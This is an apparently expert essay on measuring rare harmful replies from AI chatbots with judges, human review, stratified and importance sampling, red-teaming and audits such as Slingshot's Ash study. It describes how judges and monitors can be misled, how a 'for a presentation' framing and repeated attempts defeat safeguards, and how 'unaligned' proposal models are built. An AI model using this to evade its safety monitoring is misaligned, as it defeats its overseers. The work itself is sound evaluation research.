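Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. To meet this condition at an event rate of 1 in 10,000, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate below about 1 in 14,000. The condition can be hard to meet even for common outcomes. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none met it.

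The correction has also failed in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity estimate for one film catalogue was based on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch of customer transactions where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When a judge flags nothing, the formula can only give a rate of zero or less.

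When comparing two arms, the correction removes the bias from the estimated reduction but does not restore power. If the judge has the same error rates in both arms, the absolute reduction equals the difference in flagged shares divided by Se + Sp − 1. This division increases the difference and its standard error by the same factor, so the trial still needs 8.3 million conversations per arm.

### Reading a sample of the rest

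In two-phase sampling, reviewers read every flagged conversation and a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they read one in 50 unflagged conversations, each event they find there counts as 50 in the estimate for the whole arm.

In the invented service, the unprotected arm of 523,000 conversations has 47 events among the flagged conversations and about 5 among the rest. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would miss all 5 about 90% of the time. By the rule of three, a sample with no events would be consistent with up to 157 missed events, so the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 23%. If the sample contained one event, it would scale up to an estimate of about 52 missed events, more than the 47 confirmed among the flags. Testers are therefore better off comparing the arms on confirmed flags and using the sample to check for gross failures of the judge.

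Testers can improve the check by sampling more heavily from conversations the judge nearly flagged. Liu, Zou and colleagues compared ways of using a judge's scores to save human labels in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026). Most of the benefit came from dividing the items into ten groups by score and sampling from each group. Correcting the estimate with the scores afterwards reduced its mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. None of their outcomes was rare, but their warning about uneven sampling applies here too. Uneven sampling can backfire when the judge is confidently wrong, because the sample then contains too few of the conversations where the judge fails.

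### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference, the judge labels every conversation and people label a random subset. Testers average the human label minus the judge's label over that subset, then add the result to the judge's overall rate. On the invented service, the judge's rate is 0.109% and the average difference would be about −0.099 percentage points, which gives the true rate of 0.010%.

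This estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, but it may be less precise than one based on the human labels alone. In the running example, it would need about ten times as many human labels to match the precision of an estimate that ignored the judge, because false alarms add noise. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight. The best weight in this example is about 0.08, close to the share of flags that are real.

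Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb that the tuned version reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. R² is 0.07 in the unprotected arm and 0.04 in the protected one, so the trial would still need about 442,000 human labels per arm, 6% fewer than without a judge. If the judge's specificity were 99.999%, the trial would need 79% fewer.

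Testers also have to estimate the best weight from their human labels, but a random sample of 10,000 contains one event on average. *No Free Lunch* (2025) casts doubt on using such a sample to assess the judge, since it is too small to estimate the rate itself. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) applies the method separately to subgroups, which helps when the judge's accuracy varies between them.

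| Method, for 80% power to detect a halving | Conversations per arm | Human labels per arm |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 471,000 | 471,000 |
| Judge only, raw flags | 8.3 million | none |
| People check every flag | 523,000 | about 560 |
| PPI++ with a random human sample | many millions | 442,000 |

For a rare harm, checking every flag takes by far the least effort of these methods, because people review the conversations most likely to contain the harm. The other methods that involve people use nearly all of their labels on harmless conversations.

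### When the safeguard changes the judge's errors

These trial calculations all assume that the judge makes the same errors in both arms. A safeguard can easily break this assumption, because it often changes how the model writes. Suppose a useless safeguard adds a helpline number to every reply about self-harm, including the harmful ones. If the number makes harmful replies look responsible, the judge's sensitivity might fall from 90% to 60% in that arm. Reviewers would then confirm 90 events per million conversations without the safeguard and 60 with it, an apparent reduction of a third.

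The error can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. If a working safeguard makes the model mention suicide more often, the judge's false-positive rate might rise from 0.1% to 0.11%. The protected arm would then have about 1,145 flags per million conversations and the unprotected arm 1,090, so harm would seem to have risen by 5% when it had halved. A rise to just 0.1045% would be enough to hide the benefit. Human review removes these extra false alarms, but it doesn't recover events that the judge misses in only one arm. A larger trial would only make the wrong answer more statistically significant.

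*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison between them much less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers: its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where 1 is no better than guessing. Correcting each model separately gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

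Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that includes zero does not prove that the models can safely share one correction. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equal, the intervals included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

The problem is worse when the safeguard and the judge rely on the same classifier. If a company filters out every reply that its judge would flag, the protected arm has no flags, and harm seems to have disappeared even if the judge misses half of it. A milder version of this may have happened in a Pinterest experiment described in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). Pinterest removed content that scored above a threshold on a classifier, then used the same classifier's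 scores to estimate how much of two content categories remained. The estimated reductions were 27% and 36% using the scores, but 19% and 24% using direct labels from a language model. Xu and colleagues regard the two methods as agreeing in sign and size, and chance may account for part of the gap, but both differences are in the direction one would expect from using the same classifier to filter and measure.

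Testers can look for such errors by planting known cases. They could write 200 harmful replies in the style of each arm, including the helpline number where the safeguard would add it, and count how many the judge flags. This sample is easily large enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 60%, provided the planted replies resemble real ones. The planted set can have a much higher share of harmful replies than real traffic, because sensitivity depends only on how the judge labels harmful replies.

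### The Slingshot audit

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, used a judge and human reviewers to look for a rare failure in real conversations with Ash, a mental health support chatbot from Slingshot AI. Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot.

Ash has two main safeguards. The conversational model is trained to offer crisis resources, such as the 988 helpline in the United States, to users at risk. A separate safety classifier scans users' messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk of suicide or self-injury. The audit looked for conversations in which a user was at risk and neither safeguard provided these resources.

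The researchers took 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data. They ran a language-model judge on each conversation four times. If the judge flagged a conversation that the safety classifier had missed, two clinical psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

| Step | September | December | Both |
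|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources provided | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures involved self-injury rather than suicide. In one, the user's last message was only the letters "SH", which the clinicians took as a possible reference to self-harm. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user's urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis resources, and the user later left a grateful comment. Stamatis and colleagues call these edge cases, which seems fair, although the audit was meant to count missing resources.

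The drop from three failures to none is not evidence that Ash improved. A split of 3 to 0 has a p-value of 25% on the coin-toss test, and the researchers had also changed the threshold for a flag. Requiring the judge to flag a conversation in three runs out of four raised the share of flags that clinicians confirmed from 16% to 51%. But clinicians then never saw conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice, which could easily include one with an ambiguous message such as "SH".

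Three failures in 20,000 conversations is a rate of 0.015%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.003% to 0.044%. This interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the audit found every failure, but clinicians read none of the 19,200 conversations the judge did not flag. If one in 1,000 of these contained a failure, there would be about 19 more failures, and the rate would be about seven times as high.

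The judge probably missed some cases, because its instructions describe false positives as "deeply harmful" and exclude self-harm urges that a user is resisting with coping strategies. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound, but they also report a false-negative rate of 0 in 20,000 for suicide risk, which would be justified only if the judge had missed nothing.

Clinicians could narrow the uncertainty by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations. The table assumes the best case, in which they find no failures.

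| Unflagged conversations read | Failures that could remain, at 95% confidence | Highest total rate, with the three known failures |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 189 | 0.96% |
| 1,000 | 55 | 0.29% |
| 3,000 | 17 | 0.10% |
| 10,200 | 3 | 0.03% |

A sample of 3,000 would require about nine times as much reading as the clinicians did. They would have to read over half of the unflagged conversations to show that the judge had missed no more failures than it found. Reading 1,000 would still have been well worthwhile, because the audit cannot currently rule out a failure rate of 1%.

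Stamatis and colleagues also ran published safety tests and found much higher failure rates. On ten prompts about suicide and self-harm, each repeated 100 times, Ash gave harmful answers 0.4% of the time, rising to 10% when the user added that the request was for a presentation. Without that addition, its rates were 8.4% for prompts about eating disorders and 9.9% for prompts about drugs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to the original suicide and self-harm prompts 29% of the time. On two other test sets, nearly all the models' answers were safe.

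These rates and the 0.015% measure different things, though Stamatis and colleagues treat the gap between them as a sign that test sets may misestimate real-world performance. Every test prompt concerned a dangerous subject, unlike most real conversations. Among the 80 confirmed risks that the safety classifier had missed, the model failed to provide crisis resources in 3 (3.8%), which is within the range of the test results. The tests counted harmful content, whereas the audit counted missing crisis resources, so a conversation with both a helpline number and dangerous advice would have passed the audit. The tests also used the conversational model without the classifier and its banner.

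### When clinicians disagree

Reviewers' errors limit the accuracy of human review. In OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations, published in October 2025, psychiatrists and psychologists assessed more than 1,800 model responses and agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. In the Slingshot audit, the first two clinicians agreed in 97% of cases, compared with the roughly 64% expected by chance with the same mix of verdicts. The Slingshot clinicians had an easier task because they were checking whether a helpline number was present, while OpenAI's experts had to judge the quality of a whole response.

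Agreement of 71% to 77% between clinicians would be expected if each were independently wrong 13% to 18% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with a single clinician in only 82% to 87% of cases, so testers could not distinguish it from a somewhat worse judge.

Errors of this size would also undo much of the benefit of checking flags. In the unprotected arm of the invented trial, reviewers who were wrong 13% of the time would confirm about 41 of the 47 real events and 69 of the 523 false alarms. The safeguard would appear to remove 19% of events instead of 50%. With a majority vote of three such reviewers, the error rate would fall to about 5% and the apparent reduction would rise to 32%. Reviewers would probably make fewer mistakes on plainly harmless flags, so these figures are pessimistic. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that a majority of three human reviewers caught about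 3 percentage points more violations than a single reviewer and raised fewer false alarms. If clinicians disagree about what counts as harm, more votes help less and testers need a more precise definition of the event.

Labeling mistakes matter most when people label a random sample to measure the judge's sensitivity. If a million conversations include 100 harmful ones, and a reviewer wrongly marks one in 1,000 of the harmless ones as harmful, the labels will contain about 1,000 false events and 100 real ones. A perfect judge, which flags only the real ones, would then appear to have a sensitivity of 9%. A second and third clinician should therefore reread every event found in such a sample, which takes little time because there will be few.

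## Oversampling high-risk and adversarial cases

Clinicians who read random conversations spend almost all their time on harmless ones. Testers can save much of that time by using what they already know about risk. On the invented chat service, conversations with people in distress make up 1% of the traffic and account for 80% of the harmful responses. Suppose a risk score calculated from the user's messages does a little better and picks out 1% of conversations that contain 90% of the harmful responses. In a million conversations without the safeguard, the 10,000 with high scores then contain 90 harmful responses, a rate of 0.9%. The other 990,000 contain 10, or about 1 in 99,000.

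### Weighting back to the whole service

In stratified sampling, testers divide the traffic into strata, sample each one separately and combine the results:

p = Σ W_h p_h

W_h is the share of all traffic in stratum h, and p_h is the event rate in that stratum. For the invented service, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.009 + 0.99 × 0.0000101, or 1 in 10,000. The service can score every conversation, so it knows the weights exactly, and testers can oversample high-risk conversations without biasing the estimate. If they pooled equal samples from the two strata without weighting them, they would report a rate of 0.45%, 45 times the true rate.

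The variance of the combined estimate is

Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

where n_h is the number of conversations that the testers read in stratum h. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to W_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), the size of the stratum times the standard deviation within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman allocation. On the invented service, it assigns 23% of the reading to the high-risk 1% and 77% to everything else. The table shows what testers get from reading 100,000 conversations when the true rate is 10 per 100,000.

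| Share of reading in the high-risk stratum | Expected events found | 95% margin of error, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (same as traffic) | 10 | ±6.2 |
| 23% (Neyman) | 208 | ±2.5 |
| 50% | 450 | ±2.9 |
| 90% | 810 | ±6.2 |
| 99% | 891 | ±19.5 |

A simple random sample would have to be six times larger to match the precision of the Neyman allocation. But finding more events does not always make the estimate better. Putting 90% of the reading where 90% of the harm is gives no more precision than a random sample. If testers put 99% of the reading there, they read only 1,000 ordinary conversations. About 99 times in 100, they find no event among those 1,000 and estimate a rate of about 9 per 100,000. Otherwise, they find a single event, which adds 99 per 100,000 and raises the estimate to about 108.

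The best allocation also depends on what the testers want to estimate. Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, applies the Neyman rule to a prediction error in which a rare class counts as much as the common one. If the errors vary equally within both classes, an even split is optimal. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, an even split is about 25 times as efficient as sampling in proportion to class size.

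Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year. Dobi and colleagues give each item a chance of selection proportional to its views times its risk score, then weight it by the inverse of that chance. Every item keeps at least a small chance, because weighting cannot account for items that could never be selected. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size based on views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in a violation rate.

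Dobi and colleagues also simulated sampling that depends more strongly on the score. Using the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, and using its square narrowed it by about another 15%. Using the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Making the score much less accurate widened the interval by 63% but did not bias the estimate, which stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

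### A trial among high-risk conversations

A trial restricted to the high-risk stratum has a base rate of 0.9%. If the safeguard halves that rate, the sample-size formula gives about 5,200 conversations in each arm instead of 471,000. The expected number of events is still about 70, because power depends on the number of events.

Collecting 5,200 high-risk conversations takes about 520,000 conversations of traffic in each arm. This is slightly more than before, because the trial leaves out the 10% of events outside the high-risk stratum. Selection therefore reduces the number of conversations to review but not the traffic needed. For a harm with a base rate of one in a million, testers using the same score would need 523,000 high-risk conversations per arm, which would take the service three and a half months to collect.

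| Design | Conversations read per arm | Traffic per arm | Effect estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 471,000 | 471,000 | Whole service |
| High-risk stratum only | 5,200 | 520,000 | High-risk 1% |
| Both strata, Neyman allocation | 79,000 | 1.8 million | Whole service |

The design that needs the fewest conversations samples only the high-risk stratum and leaves out the other 99% of conversations. If the safeguard halves harmful responses in that stratum only, the total falls from 100 to 55 per million conversations, an overall reduction of 45% rather than the 50% seen within the stratum. The two figures are close because the stratum contains 90% of harmful responses. If it contained half of them, the overall reduction would be 25%.

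The safeguard could also make harmful responses more common in ordinary conversations. If it doubled their rate from 10 to 20 per million, the overall reduction would be 35%, but a trial of high-risk conversations would still show 50%. Detecting that doubling would take about 2.3 million ordinary conversations in each arm. The high-risk trial also cannot measure how often the safeguard blocks harmless questions in ordinary conversations.

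Testers must calculate the score from information that the safeguard cannot change, such as the user's first message. Suppose the score also depends on the model's reply, and a safeguard that prevents no harm adds a helpline number to every reply. If this addition lowers the score enough to move 18 of the 90 harmful conversations out of the high-risk stratum, harm in that stratum will seem to have fallen by 20%.

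### Recruiting people at higher risk

Testers can get more events from the same number of conversations by recruiting people at higher risk, hiring people to attack the model, or simulating risky users. Drug developers often recruit patients at higher risk, which FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials* (2019) calls prognostic enrichment. FDA expects the relative risk reduction to stay the same, so the higher event rate allows a smaller trial.

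In one of FDA's examples, investigators first tested the heart-failure drug enalapril in very ill patients, 44% of whom died within six months on placebo. The drug reduced mortality by 40%, so 253 patients were enough to show that it saved lives. Later trials in less ill patients needed 2,000 to 4,000 people and had to combine deaths with other outcomes because too few patients died early. The relative reduction was also larger in the sickest patients, contrary to the usual expectation. FDA notes that later studies in lower-risk patients have generally confirmed a benefit, but often a smaller one. Testers should therefore check the assumption that the relative reduction is equal in all strata.

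Predictive enrichment selects patients who are more likely to respond to the drug, so it raises the relative effect too. If only a quarter of patients can respond, the average effect in an unselected trial is a quarter as large as in a trial of responders alone, so the unselected trial needs 16 times as many people. But a result from likely responders overstates the benefit for everyone else. The FDA accepts such a trial if the drug's label makes clear which patients the trial included.

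A company can avoid this problem by using the safeguard only on the kinds of cases it tested. In a trial of the cancer drug tamoxifen, investigators used a risk calculator to select 13,000 high-risk women who had never had breast cancer. The drug reduced invasive breast cancer by 44%, and the FDA approved it for women whom the same calculator identifies as high-risk. Similarly, the hypothetical service could switch on its safeguard only for conversations with a high score. The trial would then cover the same kinds of conversations that the safeguard affects.

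A chat company could recruit consenting volunteers through mental-health clinics and collect 5,200 risky conversations per arm without searching through half a million conversations. However, people may write differently when they know researchers will read their conversations. The trial would probably also have to compare two versions of the safeguard instead of withholding it from one arm.

### What hostile test cases can show

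Red-teamers are people or programs that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Tests that rely on them contain a far larger share of hostile cases than real use does, which is called adversarial upweighting. These tests produce many harmful events, but nobody knows the weights needed to convert those events into a rate for the service. Testers can use a log of real conversations to measure how common high risk scores are, but they can't learn how common attacks are from a set of 500 that red-teamers thought of.

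Such a set can still show that a failure exists. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof", for which it doesn't matter how the testers found the failure. The set can also show that one version of a model handles the same hard cases better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues say that to estimate a rate for a wider population of attacks, testers must define what counts as success, how often attackers pursue each goal, and what resources attackers have.

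Suppose a filter removes 80% of harmful replies to hostile users, who tend to use familiar tricks, but only 10% of harmful replies to ordinary users. In a test where 90% of harmful replies go to hostile users, the filter removes 73% of the total. If hostile users account for only 20% of harmful replies in real use, it removes 24%. Testers who don't know the real share can conclude only that the filter would remove between 10% and 80% of harmful replies in real use.

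A test that finds no harmful replies has the same limitation. Kaur shows that it puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use unless testers can link the test prompts to real ones. In principle, all the harm could come from a kind of conversation that is common in use and almost absent from the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of shared wording, prompts within the public sets had an average similarity of 0.18, against 0.057 between those prompts and the real queries. This is little evidence of how well the sets represent real attackers, because the queries came from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

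Some test cases are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that it included questions about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten prompts that supposedly violated OpenAI's rules on political activities, they considered one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. Counting an answer to each of the ten as a failure would make a model seem much less safe than it is.

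Attackers also try again after a refusal. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that a safeguard halves each attempt's chance of success, from 10% to 5%, and that attempts are independent.

| Attempts per user | Users who get a harmful reply, without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 38% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 92% | 7% |

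The same safeguard that helps against someone who asks once is nearly useless against someone who asks 50 times. Attackers who learn from each refusal would do even better. Attack success rates are therefore hard to compare unless each attack is allowed the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method selected the most promising of 392 replies, while the second had only one reply. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

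Adaptation also reduces the number of independent trials. Kaur counts a campaign in which an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, as one trial, so the rule of three does not give an upper bound of 3%. A failed campaign is stronger evidence of safety if the campaign separates safe models from unsafe ones well. To help measure this, testers can run the same campaign against a model with a known weakness. If the campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failure lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it would break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failure lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.5.

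### OpenAI's reported reductions

OpenAI's October 2025 report on sensitive conversations gives estimates from real use alongside scores on hard cases. A response failed if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines on desired behaviour, so a failure was not necessarily harmful. The first three columns of results compare the default ChatGPT model of 3 October with the version of 15 August, and the last column compares the new model with the older GPT-4o.

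| Subject | Estimated fall in failures in real use | Compliance on hard cases | Fall in failures on hard cases | Fall in failures according to clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% |

The rise from 27% to 92%, which is 65 percentage points, is not directly comparable to the 65% reduction in real use. On the hard cases, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a relative reduction of 89%. The hard cases therefore suggest a larger improvement than the production estimates do for two of the subjects, and a slightly smaller one for self-harm and suicide.

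One likely reason is how OpenAI chose the cases. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the tests around cases that existing models did not yet handle well, and the error rates do not represent average production traffic. A set chosen this way favours the next model. Suppose two equally safe models each fail in 100 of the same million conversations, and 50 of those failures are shared. On a test made of the old model's 100 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 50%.

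The improvement on the hard cases is still real evidence. Each set had more than 1,000 conversations, so chance cannot explain a rise from 27% to 92%, though part of it could come from the judge grading the new model's style more leniently. In the same series of tests, the score on prompts about extremism fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.5%. Hard cases can reveal such declines early, but they don't measure how many users are affected.

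The production estimates are closer to what a reader wants to know, but OpenAI gave much less detail about them. It did not publish how many conversations it checked, how many failures it found before and after the change, its judge's error rate or any confidence intervals. If failures had fallen from 100 to 35 in samples of equal size, the 95% interval for the reduction would be about 49% to 76%. If they had fallen from 20 to 7, it would be 17% to 85%.

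OpenAI also did not describe a randomised comparison, so changes in who used ChatGPT or what they discussed could explain part of the difference. For self-harm and suicide, it attributed the 65% reduction to the new model and additional safeguards together, which makes it impossible to tell how much each contributed.

The clinicians' results include sample sizes of 677, 630 and 507 responses, but no failure rates. Suppose the 677 responses were split equally between the two models. If GPT-4o failed half the time, the 95% interval around the 39% reduction would run from about 26% to 50%. If it failed one time in ten, the interval would include zero.

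OpenAI's figures are good evidence that the new model handled the selected hard cases better, but weaker evidence that failures in real use fell by roughly two-thirds. OpenAI has since tried replaying real conversations before a release, which avoids relying on hard cases alone.

### Adversarial traffic for self-driving cars

Researchers can test self-driving cars on deliberately hostile cases and still estimate their crash rate in ordinary traffic. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), started with a simulation of normal traffic based on records of human driving. They then trained some of the simulated cars to make dangerous moves when these could cause a crash. To make this training possible, they discarded the moments without danger, which in one experiment made up 99.3% of the data.

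Each crash in the hostile traffic counts as less than one crash in the final estimate. Suppose a nearby car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at a certain moment in normal traffic, and the test raises this to 1 in 10. A crash that follows counts as one-thousandth of a crash. If the test makes two such moves more likely, researchers multiply their weights. They can apply the same reweighting to the outputs of a language model, because the model assigns a probability to each word it produces.

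In one experiment on a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one in 310 hostile tests, compared with one in 6.3 million tests in normal traffic. After weighting, the two methods agreed on the crash rate. Estimating it to within 30% took an average of 91,000 hostile tests instead of 190 million normal ones, making it about 2,100 times faster. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while normal traffic would have required more than 20 million on each, a speedup of about 100,000 times.

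This method gives the right answer on average only if every situation that can cause a crash in normal traffic has some chance of occurring in the test. Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the layout of the road, but not the weather, so a car that crashes in fog could score very well. The test also underestimated the crash rate when the researchers trained the simulated cars only on the hostile traffic those cars were currently producing.

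Later work from the same group, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), proposes a competency test with fixed scenarios, similar to a human driving test, alongside the weighted hostile traffic. The competency test shows whether a car can handle known situations, while the traffic test measures how often it crashes and can reveal problems nobody anticipated. Liu and colleagues argue against testing only extreme cases, citing a study in which over 90% of self-driving crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

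*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that Autoware, an open-source driving system, passed 6 of 14 competency tests. When a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crosswalk, Autoware had a collision in 79% of runs. This figure does not estimate the chance of hitting a pedestrian in normal driving, because the testers chose distances and speeds that made the test difficult. Similarly, a safeguard's score on hard prompts should not be read as an estimate of how it performs in ordinary use.

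In about 3,500 laps of weighted hostile traffic, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The developers also fixed a fault, found during the laps, that left the car stuck in a small roundabout. But ordinary testing would easily catch a system that crashes once every 330 miles, so this result is weak evidence that the method works for very safe cars.

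Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla on a track, where it passed all ten cases. Even if the cases were independent, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on cases like these.

The accuracy of the weights depends on how accurately the simulation reproduces normal traffic. Liu and colleagues checked their simulation by measuring how often the simulated human drivers crashed, and found 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 on real roads in Michigan. They had no real data for checking the simulated traffic density and speeds. They also gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles instead of making it detect them, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by detection failures.

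A chat company could try to build a similar simulation of users in distress from its logs, and check it against the rate of harmful responses in real use. A simulation of attackers would be much less reliable, because people who want a harmful answer look for whatever a new safeguard misses. The weights that were right before the safeguard's release may be wrong a week later. Most drivers who cut in front of a self-driving car, by contrast, are not trying to make it crash, and they will drive much the same way after its next software update.

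## Importance sampling for rare model outputs

Testers can sample replies from a proposal model, a version of the target model altered to give harmful replies often. They then weight each reply by how likely the target model was to produce it, relative to the proposal model. Researchers use similar reweighting for a self-driving car's crashes in hostile simulated traffic.

Wu and Hilton (2024) began this line of work with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which covers how to estimate the probability of an output too rare for random sampling to find. They looked for unusual inputs that lead a small model to a rare output. Most later work instead fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model's random choice of words produces a harmful reply.

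### Reweighting the replies

Let p(x) be the probability that the target model gives the reply x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. Testers draw n replies from the proposal model and calculate

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Each reply x is weighted by p(x)/q(x). The proposal produces a harmful reply x with probability q(x), so the reply's average contribution to the estimate is q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x), which is also its contribution to the target's true rate. The estimate is therefore correct on average, provided that the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the target can.

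Both probabilities are easy to calculate. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply. Small differences between the proposal's and the target's token probabilities therefore compound. If the proposal gives each of a reply's 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the target does, the reply's weight is about 1/17,000. If the difference is 4%, the weight is about 1/2,600, almost seven times as large.

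Suppose the target answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 times. With plain sampling from the target, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of replies and p is the probability of a harmful one. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires a million replies, about 100 of them harmful. Now suppose a proposal answers harmfully half the time and all its harmful replies have equal weights. Each weight is then 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. A sample of 100 replies contains about 50 harmful ones, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.0002 / 100, or 1 in 10,000. Its relative standard error is also 10%, but the sample is 10,000 times smaller.

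Real weights are never exactly equal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. Relative to the square of the true rate, it is

(1 − r + V) / (n × r)

where r is the share of the proposal's replies that are harmful, and V is the variance of the harmful replies' weights divided by the square of their mean. In the example, r is 0.5 and V is 0. If the standard deviation of the weights were twice their mean, V would be 4, and a 10% error would take 900 replies instead of 100.

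The ideal proposal gives only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the target gives them:

q*(x) = p(x) × h(x) / p

Here p is the target's true rate of harmful replies. With this proposal, r is 1, V is 0, and every weight equals p, so a single reply gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p, but it shows that a good proposal must produce harmful replies often and keep the different kinds in their original proportions.

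### When a proposal overlooks half the harm

Suppose the target's harmful replies to the prompt either comply immediately or begin with a refusal and then comply anyway, and each kind has a probability of 1 in 20,000. The proposal complies immediately half the time, but it rarely refuses, so it refuses and then complies only once in 100,000 samples. An immediate compliance then has a weight of 0.00005/0.5, or 0.0001, while a refusal followed by compliance has a weight of 0.00005/0.00001, or 5.

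A sample of 1,000 replies has a 99% chance of containing no refusals followed by compliance. In that case, the testers find about 500 immediate compliances and estimate a rate of 5 per 100,000, half the true rate. Their 95% interval runs from about 4.7 to 5.3 per 100,000, which excludes the true value of 10. In the other 1% of tests, a single reply with a weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 500 per 100,000, which is 50 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the frequent underestimates, so the method is correct on average, but any single test gives an estimate that is either too low or much too high.

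Reducing the relative error to 10% with this proposal would take 2.5 million replies, more than plain sampling needs. A proposal can therefore be less efficient than plain sampling even if it gives harmful replies half the time.

The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, which testers calculate from the weights w of the harmful replies:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

With 500 equal weights, the effective sample size is 500, the highest possible, and testers would see this value in the 99% of tests that give the wrong answer. If they drew one refusal followed by compliance, it would fall to about 1. So although a low effective sample size is a clear warning, a high one is only weak reassurance. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that testers cannot confirm from observed weights that a proposal covers harmful replies nobody has observed.

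Comparing estimates from several proposal distributions is a better check. If the first proposal rarely samples replies that refuse before complying, and the testers add one that often does, the two estimates will probably differ by more than their confidence intervals can explain. Agreement is less informative, since all the proposals may undersample the same kind of reply.

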